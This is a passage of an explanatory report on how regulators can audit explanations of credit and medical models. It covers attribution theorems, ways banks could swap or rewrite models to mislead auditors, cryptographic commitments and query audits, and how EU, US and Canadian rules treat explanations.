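B-cos networks keep the layers of an ordinary image network, but each unit multiplies its weighted sum by a factor that shrinks as the input points away from the unit's weights. With weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the factor in the common version is 0.6, the cosine of the angle between them. The output is 1.8, so for this input the unit acts like one with weights (0.6, 0). Multiplying these effective weights through all the layers gives a single weighted sum of the pixels that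 equals the score exactly. But many different sums could equal the same score, so an auditor should test these explanations with exact rewrites before treating them as a property of the function.

Bhalla and colleagues note that such restricted designs often predict less well. Their method, DiET, starts from a trained network. It looks for the smallest part of each image that preserves the output when a uniform colour covers the rest. It then adjusts the network so that its predictions don't depend on the covered area but stay close to the original network's. It repeats both steps, keeping a smaller part of each image each time.

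One test of DiET used chest X-rays in which a barely visible patch of noise revealed the diagnosis, so the correct explanation was known. The overlap between explanation and patch, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for DiET, 0.53 for the best competing method, 0.05 for SmoothGrad and 0 for Grad-CAM. On a harder version of the handwritten digits, DiET's lead was smaller, at 0.46 to 0.39. DiET also stayed relatively stable on the networks with manipulated gradients on which SmoothGrad had failed.

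DiET needs the training data as well as the network, and it explains an adjusted network rather than the original. The adjusted network agreed with the original on at least 99.5 per cent of the images, so the two are only approximately equivalent. The bank would have to put the adjusted network into use, or the auditor would be reading an explanation of a network the bank doesn't use. The supporting theorem also assumes that no information appears twice. If a form gives both gender and title, the smallest sufficient part needs to include only one of them.

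A built-in explanation may still be vulnerable to a provider who designs the network to get around it. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) leaves robustness against such adaptive attacks to future work.

### Recent defences and an old attack

In 2019, Slack and colleagues introduced a manipulation in which a model treats artificial queries differently from real records. Two recent proposals address it. One of them, *Rule of Thumb* (2026), explains a model from partial information and reports ten experiments in which certain attacks of this kind did not mislead it. LIME and SHAP almost never did well in the same experiments. With one exception, they ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5 per cent of cases.

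*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) presents AXE, a measure that grades explanations instead of producing them. AXE fits a simple model that classifies each record by its nearest neighbours, using the features identified as important in the explanation. The explanation gets a high grade if those features separate the original model's decisions well. In a replication of the 2019 attack, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* found that AXE always graded the correct explanation above the false ones.

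That is encouraging, but the decoys were easy to tell from the feature the model used. A person's title predicts a bank's decisions exactly as well as gender does, so AXE could not tell an explanation that names title from one that names gender.

### What the provider has to accept

These defences help only an auditor who can require them. A bank that wants to hide something will not choose projection when it can submit a plain gradient, which is a standard method.

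Requiring a method by name is not enough, because the provider can choose settings that defeat it. A bank that computes the projection itself could estimate the directions from men only, and a bank that runs SmoothGrad could choose noise too small to reach the steep stretch. The auditor has to fix the noise level, the number of dimensions and the reference records, and then compute the explanation or repeat the provider's calculation. For projection, the provider must give the auditor gradients and representative data. For a sparse model or a B-cos network, it must replace its current model, possibly losing accuracy. A bank may have honest reasons to refuse, so a refusal is not evidence of manipulation.

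### Limits proved for whole classes of methods

Some explanations fail even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. Second, if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method treats each feature separately. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

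A model with income as its only feature shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is an income of 0 with a score of 0, and an applicant with an income of 3 has a score of 1. Income must then receive an attribution of 1. This is true if the score rises steadily with income, so that more income would help the applicant, and also if the score climbs to 2 at an income of 2 and then falls, so that more income would hurt.

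The theorem generalises this. When someone uses such an attribution to tell which of two possible behaviours the model has near an applicant's record, the success rates that the method can guarantee for the two behaviours add up to at most 100 per cent, which is no better than tossing a coin. An attribution of zero for gender therefore does not establish that the model is insensitive to gender.

The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent functions made of straight pieces, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, and that nothing else is known about the model. Because the proof covers the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the attribution had the wrong sign in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. In experiments on tables and images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients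 performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but not on images.

The theorem has exceptions for linear models, which attributions identify correctly, and for sufficiently small changes to the input, where the plain gradient is reliable. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly. An auditor can also choose a baseline that matches the question. If the baseline is the same applicant with gender switched, Integrated Gradients assigns gender the difference between the two scores (1.8 in the loan example), which the auditor could also find by subtracting one score from the other.

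*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. When even one group of features is correlated, attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions. Attributions to groups of features can represent them, which supports treating gender and title as one item. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a result closer to the regulator's problem. If an explanation method meets certain natural conditions, someone can construct data and models for which the method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. The review presents this as a limit on what can be guaranteed, not as a reason to give up auditing explanations.

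Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can provide both recourse and stability. Providing recourse means pointing each person towards a change that would help them, whenever one is within reach. Stability means that the explanation does not change abruptly between nearly identical people.

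Suppose the score is x², and people can change x by at most 1 and want to raise their score by at least 0.25. Below x = −0.375 only a decrease in x works, above 0.375 only an increase works, and in between either works. A continuous explanation that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no advice, even though they could have improved their score. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, which is smooth but zero at x = 0.

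The theorem concerns changes to the input, not to the network, and it assumes that how much a change helps depends only on the scores before and after it. It does not apply to linear models with a single approval threshold. For other models, an auditor who rejects every explanation that differs sharply between similar applicants may reject useful advice. Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize useful advice. They also suggest reporting every direction that works, not just one, so that a person at x = 0 would learn that moving either way raises the score.

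## Making sure the model explained is the model in use

An auditor can choose a sound explanation method, fix every setting and still explain the wrong model. The bank may submit one network and run another, or change the network once the audit is over. It may also rewrite the network before the audit and then use the rewritten version. No explanation method can reveal any of this, because each method explains only the model the auditor gives it.

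Companies have adapted to their auditors before. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching advertisements. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up. This was cheaper than verifying advertisements systematically.

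### What each degree of access rules out

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access covers the weights and internal values, and outside-the-box access covers training data, code and documentation. An applicant who receives only a decision and an explanation has less access than any of these provides.

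| The auditor has | What the auditor can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation | An explanation that contradicts the applicant's record or the decision | An invented explanation |
| Queries | An effect of gender on the records tested, if the answers are genuine | Special answers for the auditor, and a later change of model |
| Weights | A wrongly computed explanation of the submitted model | A different model in use, and a rewrite before submission |
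| Weights, training data, code and earlier versions | An unrecorded edit after training | A convenient choice among many honestly trained models |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough. Auditors have far too many possible inputs to test, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also see only the combined effect of a network and any filters around it. If the bank adjusts some scores after the network produces them, auditors cannot separate the adjustment from the network's own output by querying. A provider who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

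*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit must at least query the system, because queries provide concrete evidence about that specific system and their results are guaranteed to match its behavior in practice. That guarantee holds only if the provider answers the auditor as it answers its customers. But the paper is right that an audit needs contact with the running system, since a file of weights doesn't show which model the bank uses.

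### Why one explanation cannot be checked from outside

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the provider of a remote model to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was their shoes. The provider can make a discriminatory decision, find a harmless model that ignores the forbidden features and gives the applicant the same decision, and explain that model instead. The explanation fits both the applicant's record and the decision. Such a model is easy to find, because half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore those features give the applicant the same decision. A single explanation therefore cannot show that the provider is honest.

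Comparing several explanations can reveal that one is false if they contradict each other. This happens when two applicants match in every feature the model is permitted to use but receive different decisions, because those features can't explain the difference.

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare such pairs are. They trained 30 small networks on the German credit data, then replaced applicants' values for four attributes (age, employment, sex and personal status, and foreigner status) with those of other real applicants. Replacing all four changed 4.25 per cent of decisions on average, and replacing only sex and personal status changed 0.27 per cent. They estimate that a tester needs 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident of finding a contradiction. (Calculating from the averages alone gives about 110 and 1,700.) A regulator can send that many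 queries, but a single applicant probably can't, especially if the bank limits queries per account.

### Tying the audit to one set of weights

A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, so that an auditor can recognise the file later. Changing the last decimal place of one weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The bank records the fingerprint with the regulator before the audit, and the auditor recomputes it from the submitted file. The file should contain everything that affects a decision, including the data preparation, the approval threshold and any rules applied to the score.

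A fingerprint identifies the weights, not the function they compute. If an engineer swaps two units or rotates the main vector to compress the model, the fingerprint changes even though the model's decisions stay the same. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask why the weights changed, but it doesn't prove cheating. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the bank recorded the fingerprint, but the weights could have been altered before then.

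To check the model's earlier history, the auditor needs old versions and training records. Suppose the bank has kept both the original and the rewritten loan model of Anders and colleagues. Subtracting the original weights on gender, income and tax from the rewritten ones gives (0, 400, −1000). The edit therefore added 1,000 · (0.4 · income − tax) to the model's score, which is zero for every real applicant. An auditor with both files can see that the edit changed no decision, and can ask what it was for.

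If a bank fails to keep the older file, the auditor can rerun the recorded training code on the recorded data and compare the result with the submitted model. This can catch edits like those in *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), in which Chou, Huynh and colleagues altered tree-based models trained on four datasets about credit, income and reoffending. For every person in the validation data except one, they could reverse that person's decision without changing any other prediction on the training and validation data. The model's average squared error stayed within 1 per cent of the original's. The auditor can't detect such an edit by querying the model, because they don't know what the unedited model would have answered, but they can detect it by using the training data and code to recover the unedited model.

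Training records do not help if the provider trains many models honestly and keeps the most convenient one, because the data and code for that model are genuine and rerunning them reproduces it exactly. Chou and colleagues studied this kind of selection for decisions, but a bank could do the same with explanations by training 100 networks and submitting the one whose explanation gives gender the smallest share. They propose pre-registration, where the provider records before training which models it will try and how it will choose among them. They also recommend that providers commit to public, numbered versions of their models.

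Once the file is fixed, the auditor should run the explanation method on it instead of accepting the bank's results. A bank may object that its weights are a trade secret. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to address this: an interface that lets the auditor run programs on the weights but not copy them, and a secure room on the provider's premises. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and that financial auditors work under confidentiality rules.

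In the last step, the auditor picks some of the bank's past decisions at random, feeds the applicants' records into the audited model and checks that the scores agree. The bank should not know in advance which decisions the auditor will pick. It is also safer to get some of the records from the applicants, because a bank could rewrite its own log. About 300 decisions are enough to test for a 1 per cent rate of disagreement, as when comparing two versions by queries.

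Matching decisions still don't prove that the weights match. A bank could score applicants with the original loan model and submit the rewritten one to the auditor, and both would give every real applicant the same score. The substitution does no harm if the auditor only wants to know how gender affects real decisions, because gender has the same effect in both models. But it matters if the auditor relies on a gradient, and only evidence about the weights on the bank's own server can rule it out.

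### Proving an explanation without showing the weights

Cryptography can provide some of this evidence while keeping the weights secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs for LIME explanations.

The bank first publishes a *commitment* to its weights. The commitment ties the bank to one set of numbers but reveals nothing about them. The network's architecture is public, and the settings for LIME are either public or part of the commitment. When an applicant sends a record, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof.

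The proof covers each stage of LIME. It shows that the altered versions of the record came from a random number that the bank and the applicant both contributed to, so the bank could not pick convenient ones. It also shows that the committed network produced the predictions for these versions, and that the calculation weighted them correctly by their distance from the record. Fitting LIME's weighted sum inside the proof would be slow, so the bank fits it outside the proof and proves only that the coefficients are close to the best possible.

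Yadav and colleagues tested this on networks with two layers of 16 hidden units and between 14 and 23 input features, using 300 altered versions per explanation. The bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof on a server with 64 processors. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes, and the applicant could check it in 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for the nearest record with the opposite decision took almost 5 minutes. Converting the weights to a form that the proof software accepts reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent. These networks are tiny, so the times do not show whether the method is practical for large ones.

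A valid proof prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but the bank can still rewrite the model before committing to it, as Yadav and colleagues state. If a network treats LIME's artificial queries differently from real applicants, as in the experiments of Slack and colleagues, the bank can commit to that network and prove that every misleading explanation was computed correctly. For such cases, Yadav and colleagues point to proofs of training, which show that a model resulted from a particular training run. Chou and colleagues reply that these proofs certify only that the run was possible. The provider also supplies the training data and could design it to produce the model it wants.

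### When the provider gives the auditor special answers

Many auditors will only be able to send queries, and a provider may answer them falsely. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, give the auditor a private collection of cases with known correct answers. A provider that changes its answers to look fair will get more of these cases wrong, and the auditor becomes suspicious when the errors exceed a threshold. The collection has to stay private because a provider that knows it can choose answers that look fair while keeping its errors below the threshold.

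The experiments used census records and photographs of celebrities. Providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. As the number of queries rose to 5,000, the amount a provider could hide fell to zero for only one task, recognising whether a celebrity was smiling. An honest provider's model rarely makes mistakes on that task, so the auditor could set a strict threshold. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so a dishonest bank would have more room to hide a difference between groups.

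The 2026 protocol from Godinot and colleagues hides from the bank which answers the auditor will check. The bank and the auditor agree on a long list of records, and the bank gives an answer for each record and commits to those answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample through *private information retrieval*, a form of encryption that lets the bank send the requested answers without learning which ones they are. The auditor compares a few of the sampled answers with answers obtained elsewhere, for example through the bank's public website.

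Suppose the sample has 400 records, half of them from women, and the bank wants to hide a gap of 10 percentage points. In an ordinary audit, it has to change 20 answers, or 5 per cent. If the sample comes from a hidden part of a list of 2,000, the formula shows that the bank has to change 310 answers, or 15.5 per cent, to have a 95 per cent chance of passing. If the auditor has five answers to compare, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the bank won't recognise each one, the auditor's chance of catching a change rises from 18 to 48 per cent. On real datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection, but that chance remained very small for a collection of online posts in which the smaller group made up 8 per cent.

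These figures probably make the protocol look better than it is, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough for the bank to pass, and fewer may also be enough. A bank willing to accept an even chance of passing would need to change only about 100 of the 2,000 answers, which is again 5 per cent.

### When the provider changes the model afterwards

A provider can answer an audit honestly and later switch to a different model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume the provider may switch to any model of a declared type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate of the gap between two groups stays accurate after any such switch.

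How much an auditor can learn from a few queries depends heavily on the type of model. If a bank approves everyone above some income, an auditor can order 1,000 applicants by income and find the cutoff with 10 queries, halving the range each time, which reveals all 1,000 decisions. If the model can produce any pattern of decisions, the same number of queries reveals only the 10 decisions queried. Yan and Zhang give an example in which the auditor queries a random half of one group and estimates the gap accurately, yet the company can then change the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

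At each step, their best strategy picks the query that would leave the provider the least freedom to change the model later, even if the answer were the least helpful one possible. Even estimating how many queries this strategy needs is computationally intractable, so they also propose a practical version with similar guarantees. In their experiments, the practical version limited later changes better than random sampling with the same number of queries.

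In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that no choice of queries beats random sampling when a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. If the auditor queries a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women, the gap between the two groups can afterwards lie anywhere in a range 180 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200.

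Their results on three datasets were less bleak for honest providers. On the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the best predictions left little room for later changes. But a provider could choose settings that left far more room, usually losing less than 1 per cent in accuracy. They conclude that regulators need either more than query access or certificates that providers must produce.

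With a recorded fingerprint, the auditor would not have to work out which models the bank might have switched to, but somebody would still have to check that the bank keeps using the recorded model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous audits for this reason. A simple version for a bank would compare a new sample of its decisions with the recorded model's outputs every month.

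## Deciding what an explanation may prove to a regulator

Once an auditor has confirmed which model a bank uses, the regulator still has to decide how much the bank's explanation proves. That depends on what the explanation is for. It can give a refused applicant reasons, help them contest the decision, or serve as evidence that the bank acted lawfully, and it may be good enough for one of these purposes but worthless for another.

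### What the rules ask for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where it permits them, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need in order to understand the rating. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which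 different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to disclose scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

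The words "actually applied" seem to rule out explaining a decision with a simple substitute for the model. An auditor can also use the Court's suggestion about different data, because it concerns the model's outputs, which an authority can test. The GDPR lets supervisory authorities demand all the information they need for their work, so they can see far more than the applicant can. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

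The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13*, such a system must be transparent enough for its *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output. The article grants no rights to the person the system makes a decision about.

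The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements in July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety law, such as AI in medical devices.

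The Commission's text of *Article 86* gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make a decision that they believe significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a person helped make the decision, so it could help an applicant whose refusal a bank employee signed.

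It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu does not list it among the postponed provisions, and *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027.

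Lawyers and consumer groups also disagree about how much the article will achieve. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues in a legal opinion that it may have limited practical effect given the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. One practical reason, given in the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), is that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

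In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to a statement of the specific reasons, known as an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A law firm's note on JD Supra concluded that lenders must understand their models well enough to give clear and accurate reasons, even if they bought the model from someone else. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered lenders that use AI and take their reasons from the bureau's sample forms. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. This removed the bureau's interpretation, but the act still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

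Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), treats models as a source of risk to the institution. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, tells banks and insurers to set explainability requirements that suit a model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. People who did not develop the model must review it. Banks must also give a reason for each modification, which helps guard against rewriting because a bank would have to justify even an edit that changed no real applicant's score.

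The table shows which purpose each rule serves.

| Rule | Reasons for the person affected | Evidence of lawfulness | Means to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | Only after an authority or court checks them | Yes, this is the main purpose |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No, the deployer receives the information | Partly, as one requirement for high-risk systems | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | Probably, though the article does not mention it |
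| US adverse-action notice | Yes | No, but it may reveal a problem | Indirectly |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | No | Evidence of sound risk management | No |

None of these rules treats a provider's explanation as proof that a decision was lawful.

### The argument against post-hoc explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues in four steps that the explanations methods such as LIME and SHAP produce for individual decisions cannot do what the law expects of them.

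1. **The parties' interests conflict.** A refused applicant may want to show that the bank discriminated. The bank knows this, so it has an incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest.
2. **Many explanations fit one decision.** A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method summarises the model differently, and nothing objective makes one summary the right one.
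3. **The provider chooses among them.** It selects the method, the settings, the reference data and the model itself. Each choice can look reasonable.
4. **The law's aims require true explanations.** People can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time only if the explanation is correct, and a provider with opposing interests has no reason to make it so.

Experiments on ordinary datasets, using models that nobody had manipulated, support the second step. On the German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a single model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one kind of model also worked for another, even when both models made the same decision. On medical records of people with diabetes, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different for a patient on whom they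 agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues warned that if the final AI Act, then in draft, required a strong form of explainability, high-risk systems could not use black-box models at all. Article 13 as adopted requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which does not seem to go that far. They also found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR and expected the Court of Justice to settle the question. Three years later, the Court recognised such a right for automated decisions, which makes their objection more pressing.

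### How far interests conflict

Loan refusals fit the first step well, but the degree of conflict varies. A bank loses money when its model refuses good customers, so its own reviewers have some reason to look for faults. Bordt and colleagues exempt debugging, scientific research and, to some degree, medical diagnosis, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

They also observe that a provider has more reason to be truthful in a long relationship, because it would eventually lose trust by giving false explanations. A supervisor who returns every year can create that pressure, unlike an applicant who asks once, provided that the supervisor tests the explanations and remembers the results.

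### True explanations that mislead

The experiments show that explanations differ, but not that they are false. A hundred counterfactual explanations can all be true of one applicant. Two models that disagree on 6 per cent of predictions are different functions, so their explanations should differ somewhere. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that each method measures something different, and reply that this is their point.

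However, their claim that no true reason exists is too strong for some questions. For example, there is only one answer to whether switching an applicant's gender would change the decision, and a regulator can ask for it without deciding which attribution method is right.

Letting a bank choose among true statements is still dangerous. Suppose a bank approves every score above zero, and a woman with an income of 1 pays 0.4 in tax. The rewritten weights of Anders and colleagues are 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1000 on tax, which give her a score of −0.8. If her recorded income were 0.002 higher and her tax unchanged, her score would be 0.0002. The bank could therefore truthfully tell her that 0.2 per cent more income would have got her the loan.

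The advice is useless, because her tax would rise with her income and her score would be −0.7998. She would need an income above 9, on a scale that ends at 1. Yet the bank's sentence has the form the Court of Justice suggested, a description of how different data would have changed the result. An authority should accept such a statement only if it describes a change that could happen to a real applicant.

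### Taking the choice away from the provider

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a regulator can prescribe three of the provider's four choices in advance (the method, the settings and the reference data), but the provider still chooses the model. If the regulator prescribed the gradient, the bank could submit the rewritten weights and correctly report a share of 0.06 per cent for gender.

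Chou and colleagues proposed pre-registering the candidate models, which would extend the idea to the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that the choice of model is hard to police. If a bank has found a network design that predicts well on its own data, an examiner has little basis for calling the design inappropriate, even if it happens to produce convenient explanations.

A rule that specifies which question an explanation must answer is harder to evade than one that specifies which method to use. The regulator could require the bank to report how each decision would change if the applicant's gender were switched in every column that records it, or if the applicant's income were raised together with the tax due on it. The bank could use zero-knowledge proofs like those of Yadav and colleagues to prove that it had followed these instructions, but the proofs would not show whether the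 regulator had asked the right question.

Another reply is that auditors should compute the explanations themselves. Bordt and colleagues answer that the explanations are then redundant. An auditor must be able to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it, and she could use the same access to test directly for discrimination. They add that her tests may resemble explanation methods, and that what matters is that she designs and runs them.

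Their answer is convincing for an examiner who already suspects a particular feature. Without a suspicion, she has too many possible tests to run, and an attribution she has computed herself can suggest where to begin. In the rewritten loan model, the attribution of −1000 to tax would lead her to the fault that lets a typing error of 0.01 cause somebody to be refused a loan.

The redundancy argument also doesn't apply to applicants, who cannot query the model. The explanation may be the only thing they can take to a lawyer or an authority. That is a reason to keep the duty to explain, even though the explanation proves little until someone with more access to the model has tested it.

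### Liability for misleading explanations

A written explanation commits the bank to a statement that others can later test. In CK's case, the Vienna court had grounds to doubt the agency's information because the score she received did not match the rating that led to her refusal. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the mismatch if it exists. The GDPR also provides for legal action and compensation, so a provider that gives a false explanation risks both.

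That risk deters a bank only from making statements that could turn out to be false. "Your gender did not affect this decision" is false for the woman with a score of −0.8, under both the original and the rewritten weights. "Gender accounts for 0.06 per cent of the gradient" is true under the rewritten weights, and a bank could defend it in court. A regulator that wants liability to work should require statements like the first, which say what would have happened to this applicant if particular entries had been different.

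### Evidence from outside research

Anders, Heo, Slack and their colleagues built their manipulated models themselves, so their experiments show that a provider could do the same, but not that any provider has.

CK's case is the closest real example. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the information she received was factually wrong, but the judgment contains no finding that the agency meant to mislead her. The Court of Justice considered the possibility that the agency had simply not given her the profile it prepared for the phone company. According to Reuters, Meta responded to scrutiny by deliberately removing the advertisements that Japanese regulators were searching for, but this did not involve an explanation of a model.

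Neither case documents a company rewriting a network or choosing an explanation method to deceive a regulator, and we can't estimate from them how often this happens. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that it is rare, because an applicant who receives a plausible false explanation has no reason to complain.

### What a regulator may rely on

The table combines the purpose of an explanation with the provider's incentives and the auditor's access.

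| Purpose | Provider's incentive | Auditor's access | What may be relied on | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an applicant reasons | Avoid a complaint | The explanation alone | The bank has committed itself to these reasons | Reasons specific enough for an authority to test |
| Help an applicant contest the decision or reapply | Discourage a challenge | The explanation, the record and the decision | Any contradiction between them | A test of whether the suggested change is realistic and would work |
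| Show that gender does not affect decisions | Look fair | Queries | The auditor's own switching tests, for the records tested | A comparison of similar real men and women, and evidence that the answers are genuine |
| Show that gender does not affect decisions | Look fair | Weights, data and earlier versions | Attributions the auditor computes, as descriptions of the submitted model | Tests of the outputs, and evidence that the bank uses this model |
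| Manage the risk of a model | Mixed | Full access for independent reviewers | The reviewers' own findings | A reason for every modification |
| Debug a model | Find the fault | Full access | A suggestion of where to look | An experiment that confirms it |

### A bank refuses a loan

Suppose the woman with a score of −0.8 receives a letter saying that her income was too low, and that 0.2 per cent more would have been enough. The letter agrees with her record and with the decision, so she can't find a contradiction. She can rely on it only as a statement of the bank's position. If she complains to the supervisory authority, it can test the letter's two claims.

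The authority first raises her income and tax together. Her score barely moves, and no income on the bank's scale changes the decision, so income was not the reason in any sense useful to her. The authority then switches her gender, along with her title if the form records it. Her score rises from −0.8 to 1.0, and the refusal becomes an approval. Unlike the letter, this second test is evidence about whether the decision was lawful. The authority or a court still has to decide whether the effect breaks the law.

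Testing one applicant doesn't show how the bank treats women in general, so the authority repeats the gender switch on many records. It also checks that the audited model is the one in use. If it obtains an earlier version, it can ask why the bank rewrote the model. The answer could affect a penalty, but not the finding about gender.

Suppose instead that switching gender had changed no decision and the bank's explanation had given gender a score of zero. The authority could then record that the gender column did not affect the model's decisions for the applicants it tested. Its own test would establish this, and the bank's zero would add no evidence. The authority still could not record that women and men are treated equally, because other columns, such as occupation, may act as proxies for gender.

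### A hospital debugs its own model

Suppose a hospital has trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the network makes many mistakes on images from a new scanner. The hospital's engineers compute Grad-CAM heatmaps for 50 of these images, and 40 of the heatmaps highlight a printed label in the corner. The engineers want to find the fault and have full access to the network, so the last row of the table applies. They can treat the heatmaps as a lead without worrying that somebody chose them to mislead.

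To test the lead, they cover the label in those 40 images and run the network again. Covering any part of an image makes it unusual, so they also run the network with a patch of the same size covered in another corner instead. If covering the label corrects 35 of the mistakes and covering the other corner corrects 2, the label is very probably the cause, and they can retrain the network on images without labels. If both have similar effects, the heatmap was wrong, and the test has taken them an afternoon.

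Shared interests don't make the method accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions can fail without any manipulation, so a sensible-looking heatmap is not evidence that the network is free of other faults. The data also limit what any method can find. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a disease caused by smoking, in a dataset that records age but not smoking. An explanation might give age as the reason, but no method could identify smoking.

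The hospital may later send the same heatmaps to a regulator as evidence that the network is safe, or to the lawyer of a patient whose pneumonia the network missed. It then has something to lose, and it can choose which of the 50 images to show. The regulator should ask for the results of the covering experiment and repeat it on images that the hospital did not select. If the hospital bought the network, the seller has a similar conflict of interest, so the hospital should run the experiment itself before relying on the seller's heatmaps.
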